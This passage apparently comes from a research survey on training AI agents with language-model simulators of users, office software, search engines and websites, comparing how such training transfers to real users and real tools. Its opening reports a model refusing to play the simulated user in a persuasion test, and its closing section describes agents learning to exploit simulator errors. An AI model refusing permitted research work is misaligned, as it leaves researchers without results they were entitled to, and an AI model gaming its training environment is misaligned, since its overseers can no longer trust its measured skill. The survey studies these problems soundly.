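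The persuasion table omits Claude Opus 5 because it refused to play the user, which left every agent with a score of 0. It returned an empty reply in all 672 turns that Phan and colleagues examined, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same prompt normally. The zeros lower every agent's average with Claude Opus 5, so these averages can't be compared with those for other test users. They hardly affect the comparison between the two trained agents, because the MIMESIS-trained agent still leads by about 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 when the persuasion tasks are excluded.

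### Coaching from the simulator's thoughts

The coaching method, Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation (CSD), uses the private thoughts that MIMESIS writes before its messages. After a conversation, a coach model reads what the simulated user thought and said in response to each of the agent's messages, and writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent then rereads its own message with the note in view. Training reinforces the words that the note makes more likely and gives very little weight to those it makes less likely. CSD raised the mean score across the nine test users from 29.5 to 31.1, with all the net gain coming from the travel environment. In persuasion, the coached agent beat the untrained one with GPT-5.6 and the four purpose-built simulators, but scored about half as much as the untrained one with Claude Sonnet 5 and less than half as much with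 Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Phan and colleagues had tested persuasion only with the first five users, the coached agent would have looked like a generally better persuader.

### Tests with people

Phan and colleagues did not test any of their trained agents with people, and they note that simulators from different companies may share the same biases. Their results support conclusions about how the agents perform with this group of language models, but do not show that the MIMESIS-trained agent would serve people better.

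Qian and colleagues ran a small test of their own agents with five computer science PhD students, who played the user in the turtle and telepathy games. The 4-billion-parameter agent guessed correctly in 32 of the 41 telepathy tasks with the students and in 25 with GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter agent guessed correctly in 32 with the students and in 23 with GPT-4o.

The students were easier for the agents than the simulated user was, whereas on τ-bench people were harder than simulated customers. GPT-4o could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The students treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past "but not that far", although Qian and colleagues had told them not to reveal the answers. Because the students did not play with an untrained agent, the result does not show how much of the improvement from training carried over to them.

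### When the agent outgrows the simulator's data

MIMESIS stays fixed while the agent trains with it. As the agent changes, it may start to behave unlike any assistant in the conversations MIMESIS was trained on, and MIMESIS may then become less realistic.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound that shows why this matters. Let J_real be an agent's average total reward with real users and J_sim its average with the simulator. For a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0,

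|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in one turn. δᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the simulator's replies at turn i differ from those of real users' replies, averaged over the conversations this agent would have with real users. An early error counts more because it affects every later turn. With five turns and δ = 0.1 in each, the bound is 1.5 × R_max. If the agent earns a reward only at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reasoning gives a tighter bound of 0.5 × R_max.

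This bound depends on the conversations of a particular agent, whereas the 2Tε bound for Prompt-R1 uses the largest difference over all prompts. A simulator can have a small δ for the agent that produced its training data but a large one for the agent it is now training.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. It studies simulators whose instructions include a label taken from a complete conversation, such as "ends up frustrated" or "makes a purchase". Such a label describes the user but also depends on what the original agent did.

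In their example, a shop's agent recommends one of two items. Users buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The original agent recommended each item equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on these records receives the label "buys" in half of its conversations and acts accordingly. A new agent that always recommends the first item would sell to 80% of real users, but the simulator would still buy only 50% of the time. An agent training with it would get no credit for learning to recommend the better item.

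To test this with real data, Tennenholtz and colleagues collected conversations in which people shopped for shoes with assistants that had different styles. They trained simulators on nine of these assistants and tested them with four others. With an extremely terse new assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn, while the standard simulator wrote 25.4 and expressed negative feelings more than twice as often. With a wordy assistant, the simulator wrote less than people did, at 8.8 words per turn compared with 12.0.

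The errors also grew as conversations got longer. The variance in the standard simulator's total word count was 1.8 times that of people in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six or more turns.

A simulator that writes down the user's current mood and aim before each message, based only on the conversation so far, was much more stable. In the longest conversations, the simulator's variance was 1.4 times that of people. With the terse assistant, it wrote 14.1 words per turn, and 11.8 when it could also read the assistant's instructions.

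MIMESIS probably avoids the worst of this problem, because it also writes a thought before each message, based on the conversation so far. Suh and colleagues' learned simulator may be more affected, since its briefing summarises a complete conversation. But a summary of what the user wanted should depend less on the original assistant's behaviour than a label such as "ends up frustrated" does.

Google Research proposes checking for this weakness through counterfactual validation, in which a simulator learns from conversations with one agent and is then tested with a very different one. For example, if the new agent is much worse, the simulated user should become more frustrated and critical, as people do. Gul and colleagues also argue that a simulator should respond naturally to both weak and strong assistants. On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues compared MIMESIS with human users, with GPT-5.5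 as the fixed agent. The agent they trained with MIMESIS was a much smaller Qwen model whose behaviour changed throughout training, so the comparison does not show how realistic MIMESIS remained during that training.

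## Varied and co-trained simulators as a remedy for overfitting

Phan and colleagues tried to improve transfer by building a single, more realistic simulated user. Zeng and colleagues recommended training the agent with a wider range of users after their temperature experiment. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. They argue that an agent trained with a single language model as its user generalises poorly because the model keeps giving the same kind of reply, and the agent learns whatever works on that kind.

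### One appeal and two simulated donors

In an invented example, an agent asks a simulated user to donate to a charity. It can make an emotional appeal, such as the story of one child, or a factual one about how the charity spends its money. These are the chances that each simulated user agrees:

| Simulator | Emotional appeal | Factual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| Average of A and B | 55% | 60% |

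An agent trained with A alone learns to make the emotional appeal every time. It succeeds in 90% of conversations with A but only 20% with B. An untrained agent that picks each appeal half the time would succeed in 40% of conversations with B, and one trained with B would succeed in 60%. Training with A therefore lowers success with B by 20 points, while training with B raises it by 20, so the retained gain is −1.

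Training equally with both simulators favours the factual appeal, because its average success rate is higher, at 60% against 55%. The resulting agent succeeds 60% of the time with either simulator. In a test with A alone, it would look much worse than the agent trained with A, which succeeds 90% of the time.

### Why one model keeps giving the same reply

Yu and colleagues trace the problem to mode collapse, a model's tendency to give nearly the same response each time where people would vary. When the model plays a user, they call the result "simulator collapse". In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to assistants' training data. Annotators who compare pairs of answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so the model learns to produce the most typical answer.

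A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Preference training usually maximises a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best solution gives each reply y a probability of

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose that several replies are equally good, but the annotators' taste for familiar text adds α log π₀(y) to the reward. Then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

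Like a low temperature, a power above 1 shifts probability towards the most likely response. Suppose the starting model is playing a user who hears the emotional appeal, and it would agree 50% of the time, ask where the money goes 25% of the time and decline 25% of the time. If α/β is 3, the power is 4, which turns these odds of 2:1:1 into 16:1:1. The simulated user now agrees 89% of the time, roughly as simulator A does. Raising the temperature may not restore the variety, since Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models still gave similar answers at high temperatures.

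Yu and colleagues report that training with a single simulator also makes the agent's own behaviour less varied, and that both of their remedies prevent this. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making language models' answers more diverse, explains that this matters for reinforcement learning because once all the attempts look alike, there is no better one to reinforce. If the agent in the example makes the emotional appeal 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight conversations contain a factual appeal, so further training with B would at first be slow to correct the habit.

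### Verbalized Sampling

The first remedy changes how the simulator produces a reply without changing its weights. Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several possible responses and the probability of each, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee, where the first might have a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25. In a simulated conversation, the candidates are things the user might say next, and the agent sees only the one drawn.

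Asking the simulator for a list of replies helps because even a very typical list contains several different ones. Suppose simulator A's list for the emotional appeal gives a probability of 0.5 to agreeing, 0.25 to asking where the money goes and 0.25 to declining. The emotional appeal now works half the time. If the factual appeal still works 60% of the time, an agent trained with A alone learns to use the factual one.

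This works only if the stated probabilities are reasonable. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests how well models reproduce human behaviour. On nine tasks, the distribution of answers a model stated tended to match people's answers more closely than the distribution obtained by asking it many times for a single answer. However, those tasks concern a population's answers, and an estimate of what share of people would choose an option is easier to check than a guess at a customer's fourth message.

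*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from Verbalized Sampling. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage within 100 answers when the prompt asked for a long list, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Coverage rises with the number of different answers a model names, but a simulator should also give rare replies rarely. If it drew uniformly from a list of five replies, one that should appear 1% of the time would appear 20% of the time. Still, the result suggests that much of the method's variety comes from asking for a list, and less from asking for probabilities.

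Drawing each reply separately also differs from meeting different people, because a user might sound generous in one turn and suspicious in the next. The earlier replies stay in the conversation and should keep the user fairly consistent, but nothing fixes the user's character at the start.

### Co-training with a population

The second remedy replaces the fixed simulator with a population of simulators and trains them alongside the agent. When the agent talks to several simulators, an appeal that works on only one of them gets less reward on average. Because the simulators keep changing, a phrase that exploits one simulator's current behavior may soon stop working.

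The simulators' learned behavior depends on their own reward. In a donation task, a simulator rewarded when the agent succeeds could learn to agree to everything, and one rewarded when the agent fails could learn to refuse everything. The agent would learn little about persuading people from either.

A similar problem occurs in cooperative games. In *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) point out that an agent trained with partners that weren't trained to be human-like learns narrow ways of cooperating with other models, which then fail with people. Training with a population of partners is an established way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. *Scalable Population Training for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2025) reports that this works well, but that the computation required has kept most populations small.

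### Gains with new simulators and with people

Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, where the agent tries to persuade someone to donate to charity; τ²-bench; and CooperBench, where coding agents have to coordinate their work on the same software. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved held-out success by up to 9%, and co-training raised the gain to 14%. A study with real users showed a similar gain.

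The 9% gain is the best result, so the usual gain was smaller. The study with people is the most valuable evidence, because simulators can behave alike in ways that people don't.

The gains are consistent with mode collapse causing poor transfer, but making a simulator more varied can also make it more demanding. In the invented example, Verbalized Sampling lowers the success of the emotional appeal from about 90% to 50%. A uniform simulator that was harder to persuade with emotion would also steer the agent towards the factual appeal. Comparing a varied simulator with an equally demanding but uniform one would separate the two effects.

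### Difficult behaviour from the same model

A simpler way to add variety is to keep the same language model and change how it behaves as a user. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers with four kinds of difficult behaviour. Some ask for services the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. Others chat about unrelated subjects and complain if the agent ignores them. The rest lose patience or send fragments such as "Book train, 2".

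GPT-4.1-mini plays every customer, and extra software enforces the behaviour and makes sure the customer eventually gives all the necessary details. When Shim and colleagues only described two difficult behaviours in the prompt, such as impatience and incomplete messages, the agent's success rate on booking tasks barely fell, from 93.5% to 92.4%. With their full method, which includes the extra software, it fell from 92.7% to 80.1%.

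They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,308 successful conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. One version learned only from cooperative customers. Another learned from a mixture of 40% cooperative customers and 15% of each difficult kind, and a third from a mixture with extra incomplete messages. These are the success rates in percent:

| Test customer | Cooperative only | Equal shares | More incomplete messages |
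|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| Wants unavailable services | 61.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Goes off topic | 83.1 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Impatient | 85.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Average | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.6 |

Requests for unavailable services account for 60% of the average gain from the equal mixture. An agent trained only with cooperative customers never had to refuse such a request during training. When it met one, it often looked up the same tool instructions again, apparently searching for an option that didn't exist. It made 1.86 of these repeated lookups per conversation when customers requested unavailable services, compared with 0.07 when customers were cooperative.

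This test changes the customer's behaviour for the agent trained only with cooperative customers, but not the model simulating the customer. Untrained models mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time, so with the equal-mixture agent as the reference, this agent's retained gain is about 0.7 with customers who want unavailable services and above 0.9 with the other three kinds. The agents trained on mixtures are tested with the same model and the same kinds of behaviour they trained with, so their scores show that practice with a difficulty helps with that difficulty, but not whether it helps with others.

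### Personas found by automated search

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, let a program search for varied behaviour. Their method, Persona Policies, adds a description of how the user communicates to the simulator's prompt, while the user's errand stays the same. The search starts with a short Python program that asks a language model for several personas, and it repeats four steps:

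1. The program writes personas for a sample of tasks.
2. Simulated users with these personas talk to a fixed agent.
3. Software scores their messages against those of real users.
4. A language model reads the scores and some of the conversations, then edits the program.

The scoring reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per turn, politeness and how often the user objects. A classifier estimates how likely it is that a human produced those numbers. A second score, coverage, rewards a set of personas for spreading across the range of human behaviour:

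error = (average distance from each human conversation to the nearest persona) + (average distance from each persona to the nearest human conversation)

coverage = max(0, 1 − error / 2d)

Here d is the average distance between two human conversations. The first part of the error is large if the personas are all alike, because many people then have no persona near them. The second part is large if a persona behaves unlike anyone in the human data. In a blind test, annotators judged simulated users with personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

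Chopra and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-4-31B on equal amounts of successful τ²-bench conversations. One copy learned only from the default simulated customer, and the other from a mixture that included the personas. They tested both with the default customer and with four difficult customers that another research team had designed. These are the retail results in percent:

| Test customer | Untrained | Default customer only | With personas |
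|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.0 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| Skeptical | 15.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Incoherent | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Impatient | 15.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Confused | 20.0 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Average of the four difficult customers | 18.1 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

The paper reports a 17% relative improvement on difficult customers, which is a rise of 3.7 points in the success rate. With 40 tasks per customer, the agent succeeded in 40 of 160 conversations instead of 34, and five of the six extra successes came with the confused customer. The 3.7-point difference has a standard error of almost 5 points. When the researchers trained on retail and airline tasks together, the gain was 2.4 points.

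This test changes the customer's behaviour, since the four difficult customers follow instructions that the search did not produce. Chopra and colleagues do not describe a change in the model behind the customer, so the result gives little evidence about transfer between models. The test is a stricter check of behaviour than the one by Shim and colleagues, because the agent had not trained with these customers.

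In a live study, 36 people then replaced the simulator and held 239 chats with the two trained agents. The agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of the tasks and the other agent 29.5%. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the persona-trained agent, compared with 18.6% for the other. Each agent had only about 120 chats, so the 6.9-point difference in success has a standard error of about 6 points. Chopra and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared the agents within each task. In that comparison, training with personas roughly doubled the odds of success.

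The screen partly guided how participants behaved. After each message from the agent, it could show two suggestions, one cooperative and one resistant, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. It revealed order numbers and similar facts only when the agent asked for them. Participants saw such suggestions with both agents, so the comparison is fair. But the agent trained with personas had practiced with these behaviors, so its advantage might be smaller with customers who received no suggestions.

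The studies by Shim and colleagues and by Chopra and colleagues both used supervised training, in which the agent copies successful conversations rather than searching for whatever raises the reward. The agent therefore has much less opportunity to exploit a simulator, and the results are evidence that variety gives it useful practice. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their experiments also provide evidence about whether variety prevents exploitation.

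### Variety that real users do not show

A search for variety can produce simulated users who are difficult for no good reason. One program from Chopra and colleagues' search includes instructions to the model to create "EXTREME CONTRASTS" and avoid average users. Under this program, a reluctant user withholds at least half of what the agent asks for.

Some of the personas it wrote for one task, in which Yusuf Hernandez wants to exchange a jacket, come with instructions that contradict their profiles. One is a legal clerk described as forthcoming, but the simulator is instructed to withhold his email address. Another is a software engineer who is supposed to provide everything at once, but the simulator is instructed not to give his name or email. If most personas end up obstructive, the population is less varied than its descriptions suggest.

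Coverage depends on the distance to the nearest neighbour, so it measures whether the personas span the human range, but not whether each type is as common as it is among people. An agent could spend much of its training with customers who refuse to identify themselves, although few real customers do. Shim and colleagues note that some combinations of traits are also unlikely, such as a customer who is in a hurry but stops to chat about travel.

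So far, training with unusual customers seems to have done little harm. In both studies, agents trained on an even or persona-based mixture also did slightly better with ordinary simulated customers. One reason may be that both teams trained only on successful conversations, which removes cases where the customer made the task impossible, whereas reinforcement learning has no such filter.

Lin and Tomlin raise a more basic objection to writing such behaviour by hand. They argue that telling a simulated patient to hold back information is not much better than telling the simulated doctor to ask more questions. Instructions also cannot easily remove what the model knows. Their simulated linear algebra student accepts any explanation at once and may even correct the teacher. Making the student impatient or terse would vary the conversation, but a tutor trained with that student would still get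 no practice helping someone who is confused.

### Cost and similar models

Each remedy requires additional resources. Verbalized Sampling makes the simulator write several replies for every one it uses. With five candidates per turn, the 4 million replies in one of Qian and colleagues' training runs would become 20 million. Co-training requires memory and computing power for several models. Researchers must also be able to change the models' weights, which makes closed commercial models difficult to use. Persona Policies needs far fewer conversations for its search, at most 50 for each version of the program over 70 rounds, but it depends on having real conversations from the same kind of task.

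A larger population also helps only if its members differ in the right way. In the invented example, let p be the share of training conversations with simulators like A. The emotional appeal then succeeds with probability

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

which exceeds the factual appeal's 0.6 whenever p is above 4/7, or about 57%. With three simulators like A and two like B, the agent still learns the emotional appeal, because 62% beats 60%. Training for the worst simulator instead of the average would favour the factual appeal in any mixture. But it would also let one badly behaved simulator dominate, such as a model that refuses to play the user at all.

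Neither rule helps if every member of the population resembles A. The 31 models that Zhou and colleagues compared were unrealistic in similar ways, so even a population of models from several companies might have this problem. Verbalized Sampling has a similar limit, because the model can list only replies it is able to generate. Adding a learned simulator would bring in behaviour that prompted assistant models rarely produce.

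## Agents trained on simulated tools and search engines and tested on real ones

Simulated users from several companies can share the same faults, and testing an agent with another simulated user would not reveal them. Researchers can avoid this problem when an LLM imitates software, such as a calendar program or a search engine, because they can run the real program, check the imitation against it and test the trained agent on it. They can often also train a second agent on the real program and use its score as the reference for calculating the retained gain.

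### An office simulated by o4-mini

Simia generates training conversations without any real system, and Simia-RL is its reinforcement-learning counterpart. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried Simia-RL on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving Word, Excel, email and a calendar. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini simulated all of these programs.

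Before each reply, o4-mini receives a prompt with the task, the open application, the valid actions in each application, the agent's previous actions and its latest action. The prompt also has a slot for the task's "testbed data", presumably the files and calendar entries that the task starts with. The simulator seems to have had this data in OfficeBench, although Li and colleagues describe their method as working without it.

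o4-mini first checks whether the action is on the list of valid ones. If it isn't, the action fails. Otherwise o4-mini makes up a realistic result and returns it as text, with a field that marks the action as a success or a failure. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini reads the whole exchange and decides whether the agent completed the task, which sets the reward at 1 or 0. Its instructions warn it not to rely on the agent's own claim to have finished.

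The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already learned from simulated office sessions. It then trained for 64 steps of GRPO on tasks that need one application. Li and colleagues trained another copy in the real OfficeBench environment and tested both there on tasks that need two or three applications. These are the success rates in percent:

| Test tasks | Before reinforcement learning | Trained in the real environment | Trained in simulation |
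|---|---|---|---|
| Two applications | 57.8 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| Three applications | 27.3 | 28.6 | 34.5 |

Training in simulation added about 7 points on both sets, while training in the real environment added 3.0 and 1.3. Dividing the simulation gains by the real-environment gains gives retained gains of 2.3 and 5.5, but these ratios mean little because the real-environment gains are so small.

The simulation-trained agent's lead is also uncertain. Most of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51 and 55, so this agent solved about two more tasks in the first set and three more in the second. Its lead over both sets is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 7 if the two tests are independent. The result is good evidence that training in simulation can work about as well as training on the real software, but weak evidence that it works better.

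### Why the simulated office might teach more

Li and colleagues attribute the lead to better feedback. In their example, the real environment returns a short, fixed message after a failed action. The message from o4-mini instead included the reason for the failure, which was that the agent's choice overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted and earned the reward. This could matter a lot in GRPO, because when a message helps a few attempts succeed, training can reinforce them.

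One example can't establish this. A helpful message may also give away part of the solution, and o4-mini's prompt contained a sample of a completed task. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), which also trains agents with simulated error messages, checks for this risk by having a grader rate whether each message locates the fault, gives the agent something it can act on and avoids exposing the correct answer. Li and colleagues report no such check.

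The reward may also have differed. o4-mini decided which simulated attempts succeeded, while the real-environment run may have used OfficeBench's own scoring. An experimenter could isolate the effect of feedback by keeping o4-mini as the simulator and grader but replacing its explanations with the short, fixed messages.

The reinforcement-learning experiments used only o4-mini as the simulator, so they do not show whether another simulator would have produced the same agent. Li and colleagues did compare two models as sources of supervised training data. Agents trained on 15,000 conversations from o4-mini or GPT-5 scored within about a point of each other on OfficeBench. On τ²-bench, agents trained on GPT-5's data scored 10 points higher in the airline tasks and 11.5 points higher in retail. The generating model also wrote the agent's side of these conversations, so the higher scores may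 have come from better agent behavior to copy rather than better simulation.

### A language model posing as Google

The effect of the choice of simulator is easier to study in *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents with six different simulated search engines and tested every agent with Google. The agent answers factual questions and can search any number of times. For each query, the simulator writes five documents of about 30 words. Its prompt contains the original question and the correct answer, which extends what a small model can write about, and one word in the prompt determines whether the documents should be "useful" or "noisy".

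The share of noisy results grows during training. At step i of m, the chance of getting them is

pᵢ = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where p_s is the chance at the start and p_e the chance at the end. Halfway through, the chance has covered only a third of that range, so most of the difficulty arrives late. The reward is an F1 score, as in Prompt-R1, so no language model has a say in it.

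Half of the simulators were ordinary models with a prompt. The others had also learned from real search results. The table gives the agent's average score over seven question sets. The agent is Qwen2.5-3B, and the last column uses the Google-trained agent as the reference:

| Search engine in training | Correct answers with Google (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 8.8 | 0 |
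| Prompted, 3 billion parameters | 29.4 | 0.86 |
| Prompted, 7 billion | 31.4 | 0.94 |
| Prompted, 14 billion | 31.5 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned, 3 billion | 30.5 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion | 33.5 | 1.03 |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion | 34.5 | 1.07 |
| Google | 32.8 | 1 |

Even the worst simulator produced 86% of the gain from training with Google. Some of that gain comes from learning to follow the procedure, which the untrained model barely does, rather than from search. An agent that Sun and colleagues trained to answer from memory reached 18.5%. Measured from that baseline, the simulators produced 76% to 112% of the gain from training with Google, so the choice of simulator matters more than it appears to in the table.

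The agent trained with the best simulator outscored the one trained with Google by 1.7 points, and the same method beat Google in all six comparisons across agents of different sizes and families, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. When Sun and colleagues held the chance of noisy results at 50% throughout training, the agent scored 32.6%, level with the Google-trained agent. The small advantage therefore seems to come from making the task gradually harder, which isn't possible with Google, so it isn't evidence that the simulated results were more realistic than real ones.

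### Websites and households

An online shop is harder to simulate than a search engine because the simulator has to keep track of what is in the basket, whereas one search query doesn't change the results of the next. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which was built for environments like the shop. Its simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on recorded sessions. The model reads the task, the session so far and the most similar recorded steps, then writes out its reasoning before predicting the next page and the reward. It describes each page as a list of buttons and links instead of raw code.

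The table gives success rates in the real environments, averaged over three agents that trained with GRPO. WebShop is an online shop, ALFWorld a household game and WebArena a set of working websites:

| Environment | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.4 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| ALFWorld | 72.0 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| WebArena | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

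In WebShop, agents trained in simulation did as well as agents trained in the real environment. In ALFWorld they did somewhat worse, but a short period of further training in the real environment more than made up the difference. The main comparison leaves out the untrained agents, so readers can't calculate how much of the gain from training was retained.

Chen and colleagues list the simulation-only agents as using no real data, but their simulator was trained on real data. For WebShop, it learned from 3,600 recorded sessions, or about 36,000 steps at roughly ten steps per session.

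The lead in WebArena is also less impressive than it looks. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% for the simulation-trained agents, but its results range from 9.1 to 14.5%. With 165 test tasks, the averages in the table correspond to about 19 successes for the simulation-trained agents and 11 for the agents trained on the real websites. The agents trained on the real websites had a poor training environment, because the researchers could run only four sessions at a time, some sessions crashed, and the scoring program misjudged some tasks.

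The performance of DreamGym's agents depended on the simulator. Removing written reasoning from the simulator lowered the agents' success rate from 63.9% to 55.8% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena. Agents trained with a smaller Llama simulator were also weaker, succeeding about 55% of the time in WebShop. In WebArena, a simulator previously trained on web pages produced better agents than an ordinary Llama model when recorded data was scarce, but the ordinary model caught up as the data grew.

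Chen and colleagues also prove that an improvement in simulation carries over to the real environment if it is large enough. It has to exceed a penalty for how far each update moves the agent, plus a penalty for the simulator's errors:

2 × [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action, and ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. R_max is the highest reward in one step, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If ε_R is 0, ε_P is 0.01, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, the penalty is 3.6. The total reward for a task in DreamGym is at most 1, so no improvement could exceed the penalty. Like the bound for Prompt-R1, this bound cannot explain why the agents transferred.

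### A simulator that withholds the answer

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two simulators that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions with search engines, terminals, phones and other software. In one experiment, the team trained the same 35-billion-parameter agent separately on two simulations of OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. One was run by Qwen3.6-Plus, an ordinary assistant model, and the other by the larger of the purpose-built simulators. The agent's scores on two benchmarks changed by +1.3 and −0.1 points with Qwen3.6-Plus and rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points with the purpose-built simulator, so whether training helped depended on the simulator.

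The instructions given to a simulator can matter as much as the model. The team trained agents to use tools such as databases and file systems, and tested them on real ones:

| Training | Tool Decathlon (%) | MCPMark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None in simulation | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Same simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specify what happens at each turn, such as an intermittent error or a result that arrives in several parts, and what the final state must be. The team says they help because the simulator otherwise lacks the information to give faithful replies. But the instructions also make the practice harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The whole improvement on Tool Decathlon is about four tasks.

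The team's comparison of real and simulated search is the most informative about what agents learn. One agent trained with a live search engine. The other trained in about 1,000 fictional worlds, each built around a database of invented facts so that the agent could not answer from memory. Both then took WideSearch, a test that requires collecting facts from the real web into tables. The F1 score for correct table cells was 34.0% before training, 45.6% after training with live search, and 50.3% after training in the fictional worlds.

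Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per task. The simulation-trained agent learned to open more web pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, because the simulator was instructed never to give the full answer in search previews. Real previews often contain the full answer, and the other agent went down to 1.5 pages per task.

The simulation-trained agent therefore learned to open more pages from a feature that real search engines lack. This habit helped on WideSearch, which rewards complete tables, because it finds more of the facts, but it would waste time on simple questions. The live-search agent must also have trained on different questions, since nobody can look up invented facts on the real web, so the difference in questions may explain part of the 4.7-point lead.

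### Invented results and lost state

When a simulator lacks the information to produce the right output, it writes a plausible one. In an example from Li and colleagues, the agent requests a customer's profile that isn't in the material given to the simulator. The simulator reasons that it can fill the fields with plausible data, and returns an address, a date of birth and a credit card.

Whether this does harm depends on the task. The Qwen team's simulators predict real output worst in search, where the better one scores 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 in software engineering. Yet agents trained on simulated search transfer well, probably because the skill is asking good questions and reading the results, which they can practice on any coherent documents. Invented details do more damage when the simulator later contradicts them, for example by inventing a credit card and then a different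 one three turns later.

Keeping such details consistent is difficult because most of these simulators store no data and instead infer the current state from the conversation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that an action such as deleting a file can change the state without producing informative output, and that each predicted output becomes part of the history used for the next prediction. For example, an agent might book a meeting at noon, and twenty steps later the simulated calendar might no longer show the booking and accept a second meeting at the same time.

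Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often this kind of error occurs in a single step. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran the real code to get the correct results. Seven leading models then received the complete data before the call, the call itself and the tool's program code. Each had to predict the tool's message and every change to the data. The table shows the range over all seven models, and the separate results for one of them, GLM-5:

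| Changes to the data | Tool calls | Data correct, all models (%) | Data correct, GLM-5 (%) | Message correct, GLM-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100 | 100 | 77 |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50 | 44 | 94 |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5 | 14 | 81.5 |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28 | 28 | 70 |

The models almost never changed data that should have stayed the same. They recorded no false changes on the 20 calls that should have failed, so letting invalid actions succeed was not the main problem here. With only 20 such calls, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. A simulator that has not seen the program code may do worse.

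The common error was leaving out changes that should have happened. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, partly because one mistake makes the whole prediction wrong. The best model got 72% right with a single change, so it would get five independent changes all right 0.72⁵ = 19% of the time. But no model exceeded 4% with five changes, and many predicted no change at all. Calls with more changes were sometimes easier because they repeated one simple edit.

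For four of the models, when the data was wrong after three or more changes, the message was still exactly right in 50 to 64% of cases. In those cases, an agent would see a message such as "meeting saved" and have no sign that the data was wrong.

These rates don't directly measure the error rates of Simia-RL or DreamGym. Liu and colleagues made the task easier by supplying the full data and code, but harder by running the models without extended reasoning. Their scoring also counts some harmless errors, such as a timestamp that nobody could predict without running the program.

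Specialised training helped only a little. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task got the data right in 45.3% of all calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, and it too was close to zero at five changes. A more thorough remedy, covered in Li and colleagues' survey of text world models, is to have an LLM write the environment as a program and then run it. The program may contain mistakes, but it keeps data such as a scheduled meeting from one call to the next.

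### How training finds the errors

Training rewards an agent for exploiting a simulator's errors. If a simulated calendar loses earlier bookings, an agent that never checks for conflicts finishes sooner and still succeeds, so training reinforces skipping the check.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A simulator M of a real environment E is exploitable if there are two policies with

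J(π₁; M) > J(π₂; M) but J(π₁; E) < J(π₂; E)

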